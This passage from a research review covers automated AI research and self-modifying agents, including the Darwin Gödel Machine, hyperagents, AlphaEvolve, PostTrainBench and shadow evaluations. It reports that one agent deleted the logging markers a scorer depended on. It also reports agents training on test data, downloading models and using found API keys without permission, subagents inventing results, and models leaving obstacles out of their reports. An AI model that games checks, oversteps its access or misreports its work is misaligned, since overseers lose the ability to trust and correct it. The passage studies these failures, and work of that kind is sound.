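This avoids vanishing and exploding gradients because no gradients have to be passed backwards through the run. The changes can also be of any kind. The outer loop in the coin example could adjust only a and b, but a language model could replace the whole formula with one that detects alternating heads and tails. It can also draw on published research, so a good proposal may help far more than a random change. If the result is an ordinary formula, people can read it, and it adds little computation to each step.

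The search still needs compute for every trial. *JEPA as a Transferable Optimizer* (2026) points out that every proposal requires a call to the language model, which can add a lot of overhead when the task itself takes seconds. For a large network, the training run uses much more compute than the call. ALMA tried only 43 designs, while VeLO's outer loop averaged over at least 10,000 tasks for a single update. A search with so few trials relies heavily on the quality of each proposal.

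With so few trials, noise is a serious problem. Suppose that random starts alone make a procedure's score vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and that a change really adds 0.2 points. One run of each version will rank them correctly only 61% of the time, and it takes about 50 runs of each to raise this to 98%. Picking the best of many attempts adds a further error. If a model proposes 40 changes that do nothing and tests each once, the winner will on average score 1.1 points above its true value. A search that builds on such winners can appear to make steady progress even when the procedure isn't improving.

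### Gains that shrink with scale

To run more trials, researchers test changes on small models and short runs. Even careful tests of this kind are unreliable. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimisers after thorough tuning. Muon and similar methods were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A search that tested only the smaller models would have overestimated the gain at 1.2 billion parameters by a factor of four (40% instead of 10%).

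Short runs can give the wrong ranking of optimisers as well as the wrong size of gain. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimisers can reverse during a run as the learning rate falls, so comparisons made before the end can mislead. The two-weight example has the same problem, which arises as easily when a language model or a human researcher does the search as when the outer loop uses gradients.

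The best settings can change with scale too. According to *Muown* (2026), Muon's best learning rate falls as models get wider, so a rate tuned on a small model may be too high for a large one. An automated search that tests a good optimiser at the wrong learning rate might then reject it.

Even the final pretraining loss can be the wrong score. Ruan and colleagues found that models trained with Muon adapted better to new tasks than models trained with Adam. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) found that this advantage depends on the amount of pretraining data. Muon always had the lower pretraining loss, but with enough data, AdamW models had a better trade-off between learning and forgetting when fine-tuned. Larger models reached this reversal with less data. An outer loop that minimised pretraining loss on small models would always have chosen Muon.

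Some gains do persist at larger scales. Muon, for example, was still ahead of AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. But finding out which gains persist takes a lot of compute. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) trained 2,900 models and used about 30,000 GPU-hours to compare 14 optimisers and variants. People had already picked out those candidates as promising, whereas an automated search would have to test many that turn out to be worthless.

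## Agents that rewrite their own code

ALMA's language model wrote memory designs for another model, but none of those designs changed how ALMA searched for the next one. An agent that edits its own code can also change how it searches for improvements. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) calls a system recursive if the changes it keeps alter how it produces later improvements.

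### Proof before every change

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. A later outline, in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (Schmidhuber, 2007), gives the steps:

1. The original software contains axioms about the hardware, the software itself and the environment, along with a goal such as the total of future rewards.
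2. A proof searcher, which is also part of the software, generates pairs that each consist of a proof and a program.
3. When a proof shows that running its program would better serve the goal, the machine runs it, and the program rewrites the software.

The rewrite may even delete the proof searcher. Schmidhuber argues that each rewrite is globally optimal because a proof that it is useful must also show that the machine would not do better by searching longer.

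Some changes are easy to prove useful, such as a new sorting routine that returns the same list as the old one in fewer steps. This is harder for changes to an agent built on a language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which seems certain to help a coding agent but may confuse it if the tool was designed for another set-up. A proof that the tool helps would have to cover how billions of weights respond to it on tasks that nobody has seen yet, and no set of axioms describes those tasks. A Gödel machine changes its code only after proving that the change is useful, so it never changes if it can't find a proof.

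In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery* (2007), Schmidhuber replies that if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans won't find one either. That may be true, but engineers try changes without waiting for a proof and keep the ones that improve results. Every system in the rest of this section works this way. Testing makes self-modification practical, but some bad changes will pass the tests.

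### Improvers made of code

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) starts with an "improver", a short program that asks a language model for better versions of some code and uses a scoring function to choose among them. Since the improver is also code, it can work on itself:

new improver = old improver(meta-utility, old improver, language model)

An improver's score, called the meta-utility, measures how good other programs become after the improver has worked on them. If one version raises a set of programs by 10 points on average and a rewritten version raises them by 12, the rewritten version scores higher. The design assumes that an improver good at improving other programs will also be good at improving itself.

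Whether an agent improves by rewriting its own code depends on the language model it uses. Zelikman and colleagues found that STOP's average performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. A weak model's bad edits probably damage the code that has to make the next edits, so both errors and improvements can compound.

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), or ADAS, uses a "meta agent" to design other agents, which then solve the tasks. In each round, the meta agent reads an archive of earlier designs, describes a new idea, writes the code and checks twice that the idea is new. If the new agent produces errors during evaluation, the meta agent can try up to five times to repair it. The archive gives the meta agent better examples over time, but the meta agent's own code never changes, so ADAS isn't recursive in the survey's sense.

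### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) combines the archive with an agent that edits itself. It begins with one coding agent that has a frozen language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round goes as follows:

1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. The parent examines logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature.
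3. The parent adds that feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest children go on to a total of 200 (these are the numbers for SWE-bench).
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few children. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, a follow-up project, give the formula for a very similar rule:

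weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − midpoint))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

The midpoint is the average of the three best scores. If it is 0.50, an agent that scores 0.50 and has four children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that scores 0.40 and has no children gets 0.27. The lower-scoring agent is therefore almost three times as likely to be the next parent.

After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems from Python projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. About a third of the apparent gain on Polyglot was therefore specific to those 50 tasks.

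The rest of the gain seems to be real. The agent had learned to view files by line, to replace individual strings instead of whole files, and to make several attempts and have a model pick the best. Zhang, Hu and colleagues then put newer models into the finished scaffold. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score. The agent that evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%.

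Two comparisons help explain the gains. When the original agent made all the edits, as in ADAS, progress was good at first but soon tapered off. When the researchers removed the archive, so that each agent could build only on the latest version, a bad edit made later improvement harder. With the archive, two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors had scored worse than their parents.

A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and, by the paper's estimate, cost about $22,000, or $275 per new agent. Most of the new agents were worse than the best one found up to that point.

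The DGM also gamed a score. In a side experiment, the researchers asked it to reduce how often agents falsely claimed to have used a tool. The scoring function detected these false claims through special markers in the agent's logs. One descendant agent got a perfect score by deleting the code that logged the markers, despite instructions not to. The agent couldn't edit the scoring function but could still change its input, so a fixed evaluator is not enough to prevent gaming.

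### Editing the improver

In the DGM, an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself, because both are programming tasks. Getting better at writing poetry wouldn't have the same effect. The DGM also relies on a handcrafted step, which agents can't change, to turn test logs into instructions for the next edit. A hyperagent removes both restrictions by combining the task agent and the meta agent in one program and letting the meta agent edit all of it, including itself.

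Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested hyperagents on predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and on writing reward functions to train a simulated robot. These are median scores on unseen test tasks over five runs:

| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM, designed for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM, customised by people for each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
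| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents with no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The first column exaggerates the improvement. A coin toss would get half the paper decisions right, and the starting agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. A rise from 0.5 to 0.71 is a fairer measure of what the hyperagents learned about judging papers. Their lead over the customised DGM was not statistically significant, so the main benefit is that people no longer have to do the customising.

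Other researchers have made different parts of the improver editable. In *MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026), an agent's written instructions for a task change quickly, while its instructions for diagnosing failures and proposing edits change more slowly. Both change because a set of instructions can score well today and still produce weak descendants. For the same reason, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), judges an agent partly by its descendants. A summary of MetaSkill-Evolve by Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) reports gains of 23.5, 16.1 and 1.9 points on three benchmarks over a model with no instructions. That comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of editing the improver, although the full system also beat a version that evolved only the task instructions.

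Envisioning's *Meta^n (Recursive Self-Improvement through Emergent Depth)* (2026) describes Metaⁿ, a system by researchers at the University of Minnesota and Seoul National University that keeps one improvement operation fixed and applies it repeatedly to its own output. According to DAIR.AI's summary of the paper, systems that edit themselves have to leave some of their editing machinery unchanged to stay stable, which limits them to about two levels. To avoid this limit, Metaⁿ adds levels until the results converge. It reportedly beat earlier self-improving agents on all eight families of benchmarks. But convergence means that further rounds change very little, so this kind of recursion levels off by design.

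### What may change and what stays fixed

| System | Code that solves the task | Code that makes improvements | Model weights | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has any | Only with a proof under the current goal |
| STOP | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| ADAS | Yes | No | No | No |
| DGM | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Hyperagents | Yes | Yes, except the choice of parents | No | No |
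| AlphaEvolve | Yes | No | No | No |

The last two columns show how far practice is from Schmidhuber's design. In principle, a DGM agent could rewrite the script that trains its language model, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues left this to future work because training such models takes so much computation. In *RSIFlow* (2026), the task agent's weights can change from round to round, but the model behind the meta agent stays fixed.

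*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) surveyed 45 recent systems and found that 69% improve against a target that a machine can check for free. Evaluators rarely change. Exceptions include the research agents described by Chen and colleagues, which strengthen the rubrics used to judge their reports, and Escher-Loop, whose benchmark changes along with its agents. A changing evaluator could keep tasks at a useful difficulty, but it makes progress harder to measure because a higher score might only mean that the test got easier.

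### AlphaEvolve and Gemini

Some results from AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system, have been used in making the models it runs on, but the system doesn't rewrite itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its method. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, a language model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator, which the user normally supplies, scores the new versions. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve's search procedure stays fixed.

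Novikov and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that their system found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. The system also found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications in a kernel, a small program that carries out heavy calculations on a chip. This made the kernel, which is used in training Gemini, 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve has also improved circuit designs, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions that some of these went into production chips.

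This is a feedback loop, since Gemini models generated the code that made Gemini cheaper to train. A 1% saving is worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but it barely speeds up the loop. Judging by the two figures for the kernel, it accounted for only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. To keep reducing training time, AlphaEvolve would have to find improvements in many other parts of the process. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said that each cycle takes months.

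The DGM improves the agent that makes the edits, but not the model inside it. AlphaEvolve improves the production of new models while leaving its own search procedure unchanged.

### How much of the improvement is real

A higher benchmark score can come from a better scaffold, or harness, but also from shortcuts or more computation per task. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) devised a way to separate these causes. Suppose an evolved scaffold raises a model's score from 20 to 60. If disabling the known shortcuts lowers the score to 35, overfitting accounts for 25 points of the gain. If the original scaffold scores 30 when given as much computation as the evolved one, computation accounts for another 10. A better design explains at most the remaining 5 points, since some shortcuts may have gone unnoticed.

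They applied this method to three frameworks that evolve scaffolds and 11 models, and found significant gains in 21 of 25 combinations. Averaging their results for each benchmark gives these shares of the gain:

| Benchmark | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| Mathematics (LiveMath) | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| Creative answers (CREATE) | 0% | 75% | 25% |
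| Programming (SWE-bench) | 5% | 6% | 90% |

In one run on household tasks, the scaffold grew from 66 lines to 503 and solved every task in the search set without calling the language model. It had become an ordinary program with a table listing where 47 kinds of object are usually found.

The programming results are more encouraging and suggest that much of the DGM's gain on SWE-bench may also be real. But a gain can be largely free of shortcuts and still not transfer to new tasks. In two of the five programming cases, the evolved scaffold did worse than the original on new tasks, even though Ding and colleagues had found no shortcuts in it.

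*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared scaffold evolution with making more attempts at each task. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, three models solved an average of 68.2% of the tasks with the starting scaffold. Five parallel attempts, with the model selecting one as its answer, raised this to 72.3%, while five rounds of scaffold evolution lowered it to 67.4%. When both methods could use the tasks' own tests as feedback, parallel attempts solved 82.0% of the tasks and evolution solved 79.0%, counting the best of five attempts for each.

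This comparison favours simple methods, because a scaffold can be reused without further search and five rounds is far fewer than the DGM's 80. Still, the DGM paper made no such comparison, which matters especially because one of the DGM's own discoveries was to make several attempts. Evolution did much better in long games with unfamiliar rules, beating repeated refinement on equal budgets by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on EdgeBench games. Scaffold changes seem most useful where an agent has a lot to learn about its environment and gets detailed feedback along the way.

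### Whether later generations improve faster

Better agents are not enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Later agents also have to be better at producing improvements, and the advantage has to keep growing. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested the first of these conditions directly. They took hyperagents that had evolved on paper decisions and robot rewards and gave them a new job, which was to produce an agent that grades solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The meta agent stayed fixed during each test and had 50 attempts:

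| Carried over from the earlier runs | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

The evolved meta agents were clearly better improvers than the original. They had built tools to track scores across generations, and they kept notes on what had gone wrong, such as an overcorrection that had cut accuracy on paper decisions from 61% to 52%. Agents from the customised DGM gained nothing on the same test, so the skill seems to come from editing the improver. The size of the gain is less informative because the starting grader again scored zero for using the wrong format.

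Earlier experience gave the meta agents a head start that didn't keep growing, and there is no sign that this experience made them improve faster and faster. In longer runs of 200 rounds, in which the agents could keep editing themselves, those with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those starting from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. The experienced agents had already reached 0.63 after 50 attempts with no self-editing.

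Part of this levelling off may come from the benchmark, since accuracy gets harder to raise as it approaches its limit. A hand-built grader scored 0.67, and hyperagents that started from it reached 0.70, so 0.64 was not the highest possible score. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. A stronger test would take meta agents from many stages of one long run and give each the same starting agent, unfamiliar task and budget. Acceleration would require the gains to keep rising from stage to stage, but the published test compares only an initial meta agent with evolved ones.

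Gains probably also level off because the language model is frozen. A scaffold can give the model better tools, a memory and more attempts, but once it uses the model's abilities well, further edits help less. The DGM's scaffold helped more with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the model it had evolved on, so a new model can make an old scaffold more valuable. Agents that also improved the model could in principle avoid this limit, but they would need a training run to test each change to the model.

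## Engineering and judgement in automated AI research

Most of an AI laboratory's work is deciding which changes to a model are worth a training run, making those changes, and working out whether they helped. Agents now do much of the engineering, but there is far less evidence that they can make the decisions.

### From a question to a larger model

Suppose a laboratory wonders whether a new optimiser would train its next model faster than AdamW. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide this kind of research into stages that run from ideas to analysis. A slightly finer division gives six steps:

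| Step | The optimiser example | What agents do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Decide that optimisers deserve more effort than, say, better data | Suggest reasonable ideas, while people set the priorities |
| Designing an experiment | Choose model sizes, run lengths and a fair tuning budget for both optimisers | Draw up plausible plans, but often rely on small or artificial datasets |
| Writing and debugging code | Implement the optimiser and fix the crashes | Most of the work at some laboratories |
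| Running it on a cluster | Spread the runs over many machines and restart those that fail | Manage rented GPUs and hundreds of small runs |
| Reading the result | Tell a real gain from noise or from a badly tuned AdamW | Produce statistics and catch some errors, but draw conclusions that are too broad |
| Deciding what to scale up | Commit a full training run to the new optimiser | Little on their own |

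Agents do best at steps where mistakes show up quickly. A crash appears within minutes, but a badly chosen research question may waste months before anyone notices.

Large training runs are a partial exception. According to Chan and colleagues, monitoring one involves rules of thumb and improvised interventions, and there is little data on how well AI does it. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI has since said other models played a significant role in supervising GPT-6 Astra's training. It is unclear from that claim how many decisions the models made without a person.

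### Tests with a fixed score

Karpathy's autoresearch, a small program that he released in March 2026, automates the middle of the list. It goes as follows:

1. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model.
2. The code trains the model for five minutes on one GPU.
3. A script that the agent may not change measures the model's error on new text.
4. If the error has fallen, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the previous version and tries something else.

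Karpathy reported that an agent tried about 700 changes over about two days and found around 20 that helped. The 20 or so changes combined also improved a larger model, cutting the time it needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

The test on the larger model matters because some of the best results from 700 noisy trials will be luck, and because five-minute runs favour changes that help early in training. The 11% saving is therefore good evidence that an agent can tune training code unattended. But Karpathy had chosen the model, the error measure and the time limit. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) groups autoresearch with other experiments in which agents improve a fixed, narrow metric. Agents have beaten human experts in some of these.

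Anthropic uses a similar task to test its models. Claude receives code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor and has to make it run as fast as possible. Successive Claude models raised the average speed-up from about 3 times to about 52 times. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

That is a very large improvement in an engineering skill, but it doesn't mean that Claude could make Anthropic's own training 52 times faster. The test measures speed relative to unoptimised code, whereas engineers have already spent years optimising the code that trains frontier models. The 1% that AlphaEvolve cut from Gemini's training time is a better guide to the gains that remain in a mature system.

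*PostTrainBench* (2026), by Rank and colleagues, covers more of the pipeline. It tests agents on post-training, which turns a base model that only continues text into a useful assistant. The agent gets a base model, a target benchmark, one H100 GPU and ten hours, and has to find data, choose a training method, run it and improve on the result. According to *TrainExplorer* (2026), PostTrainBench uses seven benchmarks, covering mathematics, programming, science, medicine, conversation and the use of software tools, and pairs each with four small base models, for 28 combinations.

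The best agent in the original paper scored 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions post-trained by the models' own developers. The developers had far more time and computing power, but they were training general assistants, while the agent could concentrate on one benchmark. With such a narrow target, agents sometimes beat the developers. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Gemma-3-4B to 89% on the tool-use benchmark, while Google's own version scored 67%.

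Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or using API keys they had found to generate data without permission. Each of these raises the score without any improvement in post-training skill, so people need to check the results by hand.

Researchers have since raised scores on the benchmark by organising the agent's work. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several such systems. DataMaster records alternative datasets and the results of each. AutoTrainess gives the agent separate procedures for planning, preparing data, training and evaluation, and *TrainExplorer* notes that these incorporate human training expertise. These gains suggest that agents had been losing points through poor organisation as well as a lack of technical skill. RSI-Dojo instead generates many post-training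 tasks so that a model can learn to do them from its own attempts, much as earlier models learned programming.

### Six days on an unpublished question

All these tests use a measure of success that someone chose in advance. Open-ended research has no such measure, so developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences. One of three manuscripts by the AI Scientist-v2, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop.

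Kirgis and colleagues consider peer review a weak test. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the ones accepted. If each poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

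In their alternative, the shadow evaluation, an agent receives the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model such as TabPFN, a transformer that learns from tables of examples in its input, is given data unlike those examples. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question with $3,000 of API credit, further credit for GPUs, open access to the web and a virtual machine. It could start subagents and ask for AI reviews of its drafts. The original deadline was five days, but the researchers added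 a sixth so that the agents could make the improvements they had proposed.

Both papers failed clearly. On a scale where 6 is a strong accept, the personas paper scored 2 and the TabPFN paper 1. The authors criticised the choice of data, the reasoning and the writing. They also said that the literature reviews were good, that the first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, and that the agents had produced a few minor findings of interest.

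The agents got past every technical obstacle except one bug in the scaffold, which people had to fix. They debugged rented GPUs, ran hundreds of experiments, retrieved reviews by email and compiled complete papers. This surprised the research team. Before the runs, 9 of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about it had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

Most of the damage came from a few early decisions. The personas agent had planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours. It tried the first, saw some positive results and stopped exploring after 5 hours. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, based mostly on small tests with artificial changes to the data. It then argued that no detector of the intended kind could exist, though a handful of failed signals can't rule out all the others. Viet Nguyen, who graded the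 paper, called this argument "a huge leap".

Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed direction after that. They had the resources to start again, since each used less than half its API credit and could have launched a subagent with no knowledge of the failed approaches.

Over fifteen rounds, the AI reviewers in the agents' own review procedure never recommended accepting the papers, and they raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The serious objections were mixed in with many small ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

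The agents also lost track of instructions. Both papers exceeded the page limit, which would have led NeurIPS to reject them without review, and one agent never used the paid review it had been given. However, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents started with marketable claims and abandoned them when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

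A different model and scaffold gave a similar result. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, attempted the TabPFN question with the same $3,000 budget, and its paper also made no new contribution. It did find a dataset with real changes in it, which was an improvement, but it spent its budget in just over two days and had little left when it began to test its best candidate at a larger scale.

The researchers also asked Claude Fable 5 to repair the scaffold after some pilot runs. The model made sweeping changes based on a single example and did not fix the underlying problems. An agent that edits scaffolds therefore needs some of the same judgement as one that writes papers.

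Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. These biases could explain a narrow rejection, but probably not scores of 1 and 2, especially since the AI reviewers made many of the same criticisms. It is harder to tell how far the result generalises. The agents had to produce a paper, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results. And nobody knows how much of a frontier laboratory's progress depends on open-ended questions like these rather than on improving metrics that people have already chosen.

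### How the laboratories measure automation

AI companies can observe real research instead of setting tests, but each company defines its own measure. Anthropic's simplest measure is the share of code written by Claude among all code accepted into its shared codebase. *When AI builds itself* reports that this share was over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning Claude has the main role and people supervise. The figure was under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and language models tend to favour their own writing, so both figures may be too high. The rise is harder to dismiss, because a constant bias would have inflated both. Claude may lead the projects that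 are easiest to hand over, so its share of the progress can't be inferred from its share of the work.

OpenAI defines an "automated research intern" as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building one, and the newsletter Latent Space reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, used the term for GPT-6 Astra. The word "intern" implies more independence than the system has shown. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The automated AI researcher that OpenAI wants by 2028 would have to handle much longer and less clearly defined work.

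OpenAI also has an index for recursive self-improvement, a combined score on tasks from its own research, including debugging research systems, speeding up kernels, running experiments and improving another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. Sol also post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family, from a fairly loose prompt. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page safety report on the models never mentions it.

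OpenAI makes its formal assessment under its Preparedness Framework, a policy that sets safety requirements according to a model's capabilities. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The next threshold, Critical, requires fully automated AI research or progress that stays several times faster for months.

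No model in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, reached High. Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had, making it the first such model that the company released to outside users. GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, did not qualify. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, lists five tests from the assessment:

- Internal Research Debugging: find out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, using its code and logs.
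- KernelGen 1P: write a kernel for an OpenAI chip that runs faster than a reference version and gives the same output.
- NanoGPT: reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy.
- PostTrainBench Lite: improve an already trained model at a given task within a fixed budget.
- MLE-Bench Revised: train a model on data from a machine-learning competition, and compare its predictions with reference solutions.

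These tests fit the definition of High, which describes a good engineer. Research debugging comes closest to testing judgement, because the model has to interpret a failure, but the question still has a known answer. No test in the list requires a model to choose a research question or abandon an unpromising one. Mowshowitz calls the rise on NanoGPT "a huge jump", but thinks the tests are good enough only when combined with experience from internal use.

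The tests also change too often to form a long series. Of the four in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, only MLE-Bench remains, in a revised form. One finding about GPT-6.2 is that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they described their work. This matters for any laboratory that relies on agents' reports, because a researcher who isn't told that half the runs crashed may draw the wrong conclusion from the rest.

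### More code and faster research

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If writing code takes 40% of a researcher's week and AI makes that part ten times faster, the same work takes 64% of a week. The researcher then gets 1.56 times as much done, even if AI writes every line. The gain is smaller if the code takes longer to review, and smaller still if some of it is for experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before.

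Asking researchers how much AI helps them doesn't solve the problem. In a 2025 study, METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

The result applies to tools from early 2025 and to people working on code they already understood, so it doesn't show that AI slows developers down today. It is still useful because the developers' estimates of the effect differed from the measured effect by almost 40 percentage points, which is a good reason to distrust other self-reports.

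In METR's follow-up with newer tools, published in February 2026, AI reduced working time by an estimated 18% for developers from the first experiment and 4% for new recruits, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks because they might have had to do them without it. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the experiment likely underestimated its benefit. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time spent on each task. METR concluded that AI was probably helping developers more than in early 2025, but that its data was only weak evidence of how much, and it decided to redesign the experiment.

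Self-reports probably overstate how much AI raises productivity, and randomized trials have started to understate it. Chan and colleagues recommend combining several measures, including how researchers divide their time and how a company splits its spending between staff and computing. For AI research, counting finished results would help most. If agents double a team's productivity, the team should answer about twice as many research questions of similar difficulty in a year.

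### Whether judgement can be learned

Good research judgement is valuable because testing ideas takes so much computing power. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power for 100 large experiments a year. If one idea in 20 works, it gets 5 improvements. If better judgement raises the success rate to one in 5, it gets 20, as many as it would get from four times the computing power at the original success rate.

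One view is that judgement will remain the bottleneck after agents take over the engineering. Reinforcement learning needs a verifier, and it may take months to learn whether a research direction was good. The signal is also noisy, because a good idea can fail through a bug and a poor one can succeed by luck. The shadow evaluations fit this view, since the agents' engineering was good but their decisions were bad. Kirgis and colleagues also cite an experiment by the research organisation Epoch AI in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times and kept notes on what they had learned, but did not improve.

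The other view is that judgement is a skill like programming and that models are already acquiring it. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) provide some direct evidence in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They gave a system pairs of research ideas and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, a trained version of GPT-4.1 that could look up earlier papers chose correctly 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for human experts. Leading models without this training did no better than chance, which suggests that at least part of judgement can be trained on published research results.

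Comparing two finished ideas is much easier than doing research, though, because someone else has thought of both and a benchmark measures which is better. The agents in the shadow evaluations also did well early on, and their first hypotheses impressed the graders. They failed later, when the first results were disappointing and they had to decide whether to run a stronger test, rethink the question or give up.

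AI reviewers might supply a training signal for those later decisions. They recognised that the papers were poor even when the agents couldn't improve them, and in principle training can use this gap between judging a paper and improving it. However, Kirgis and colleagues note that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. One of the outside review tools mistakenly recommended accepting early drafts. A simple check would be to mix the original authors' papers with the agents' and see whether the same reviewers can tell which are which.

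The view that judgement can be learned seems more plausible in the long run. Practice on shorter projects might correct several of the agents' errors, such as trusting tiny datasets and stopping with money left. But the failures recurred in a second leading model with a different scaffold, which makes a quick fix less likely. No one has published a shadow evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra or its closest rivals, so it is unclear how much has changed since the summer of 2026.

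#### Measuring what is interesting

David Africa, who graded the personas paper, said the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as it discarded each one. If a program could measure how interesting a question is, it could reward an agent for choosing better ones. Schmidhuber proposed such a measure in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery*, the 2007 paper that also defended the Gödel machine. Data is interesting to a learner, on his account, to the extent that studying it lets the learner describe it more briefly:

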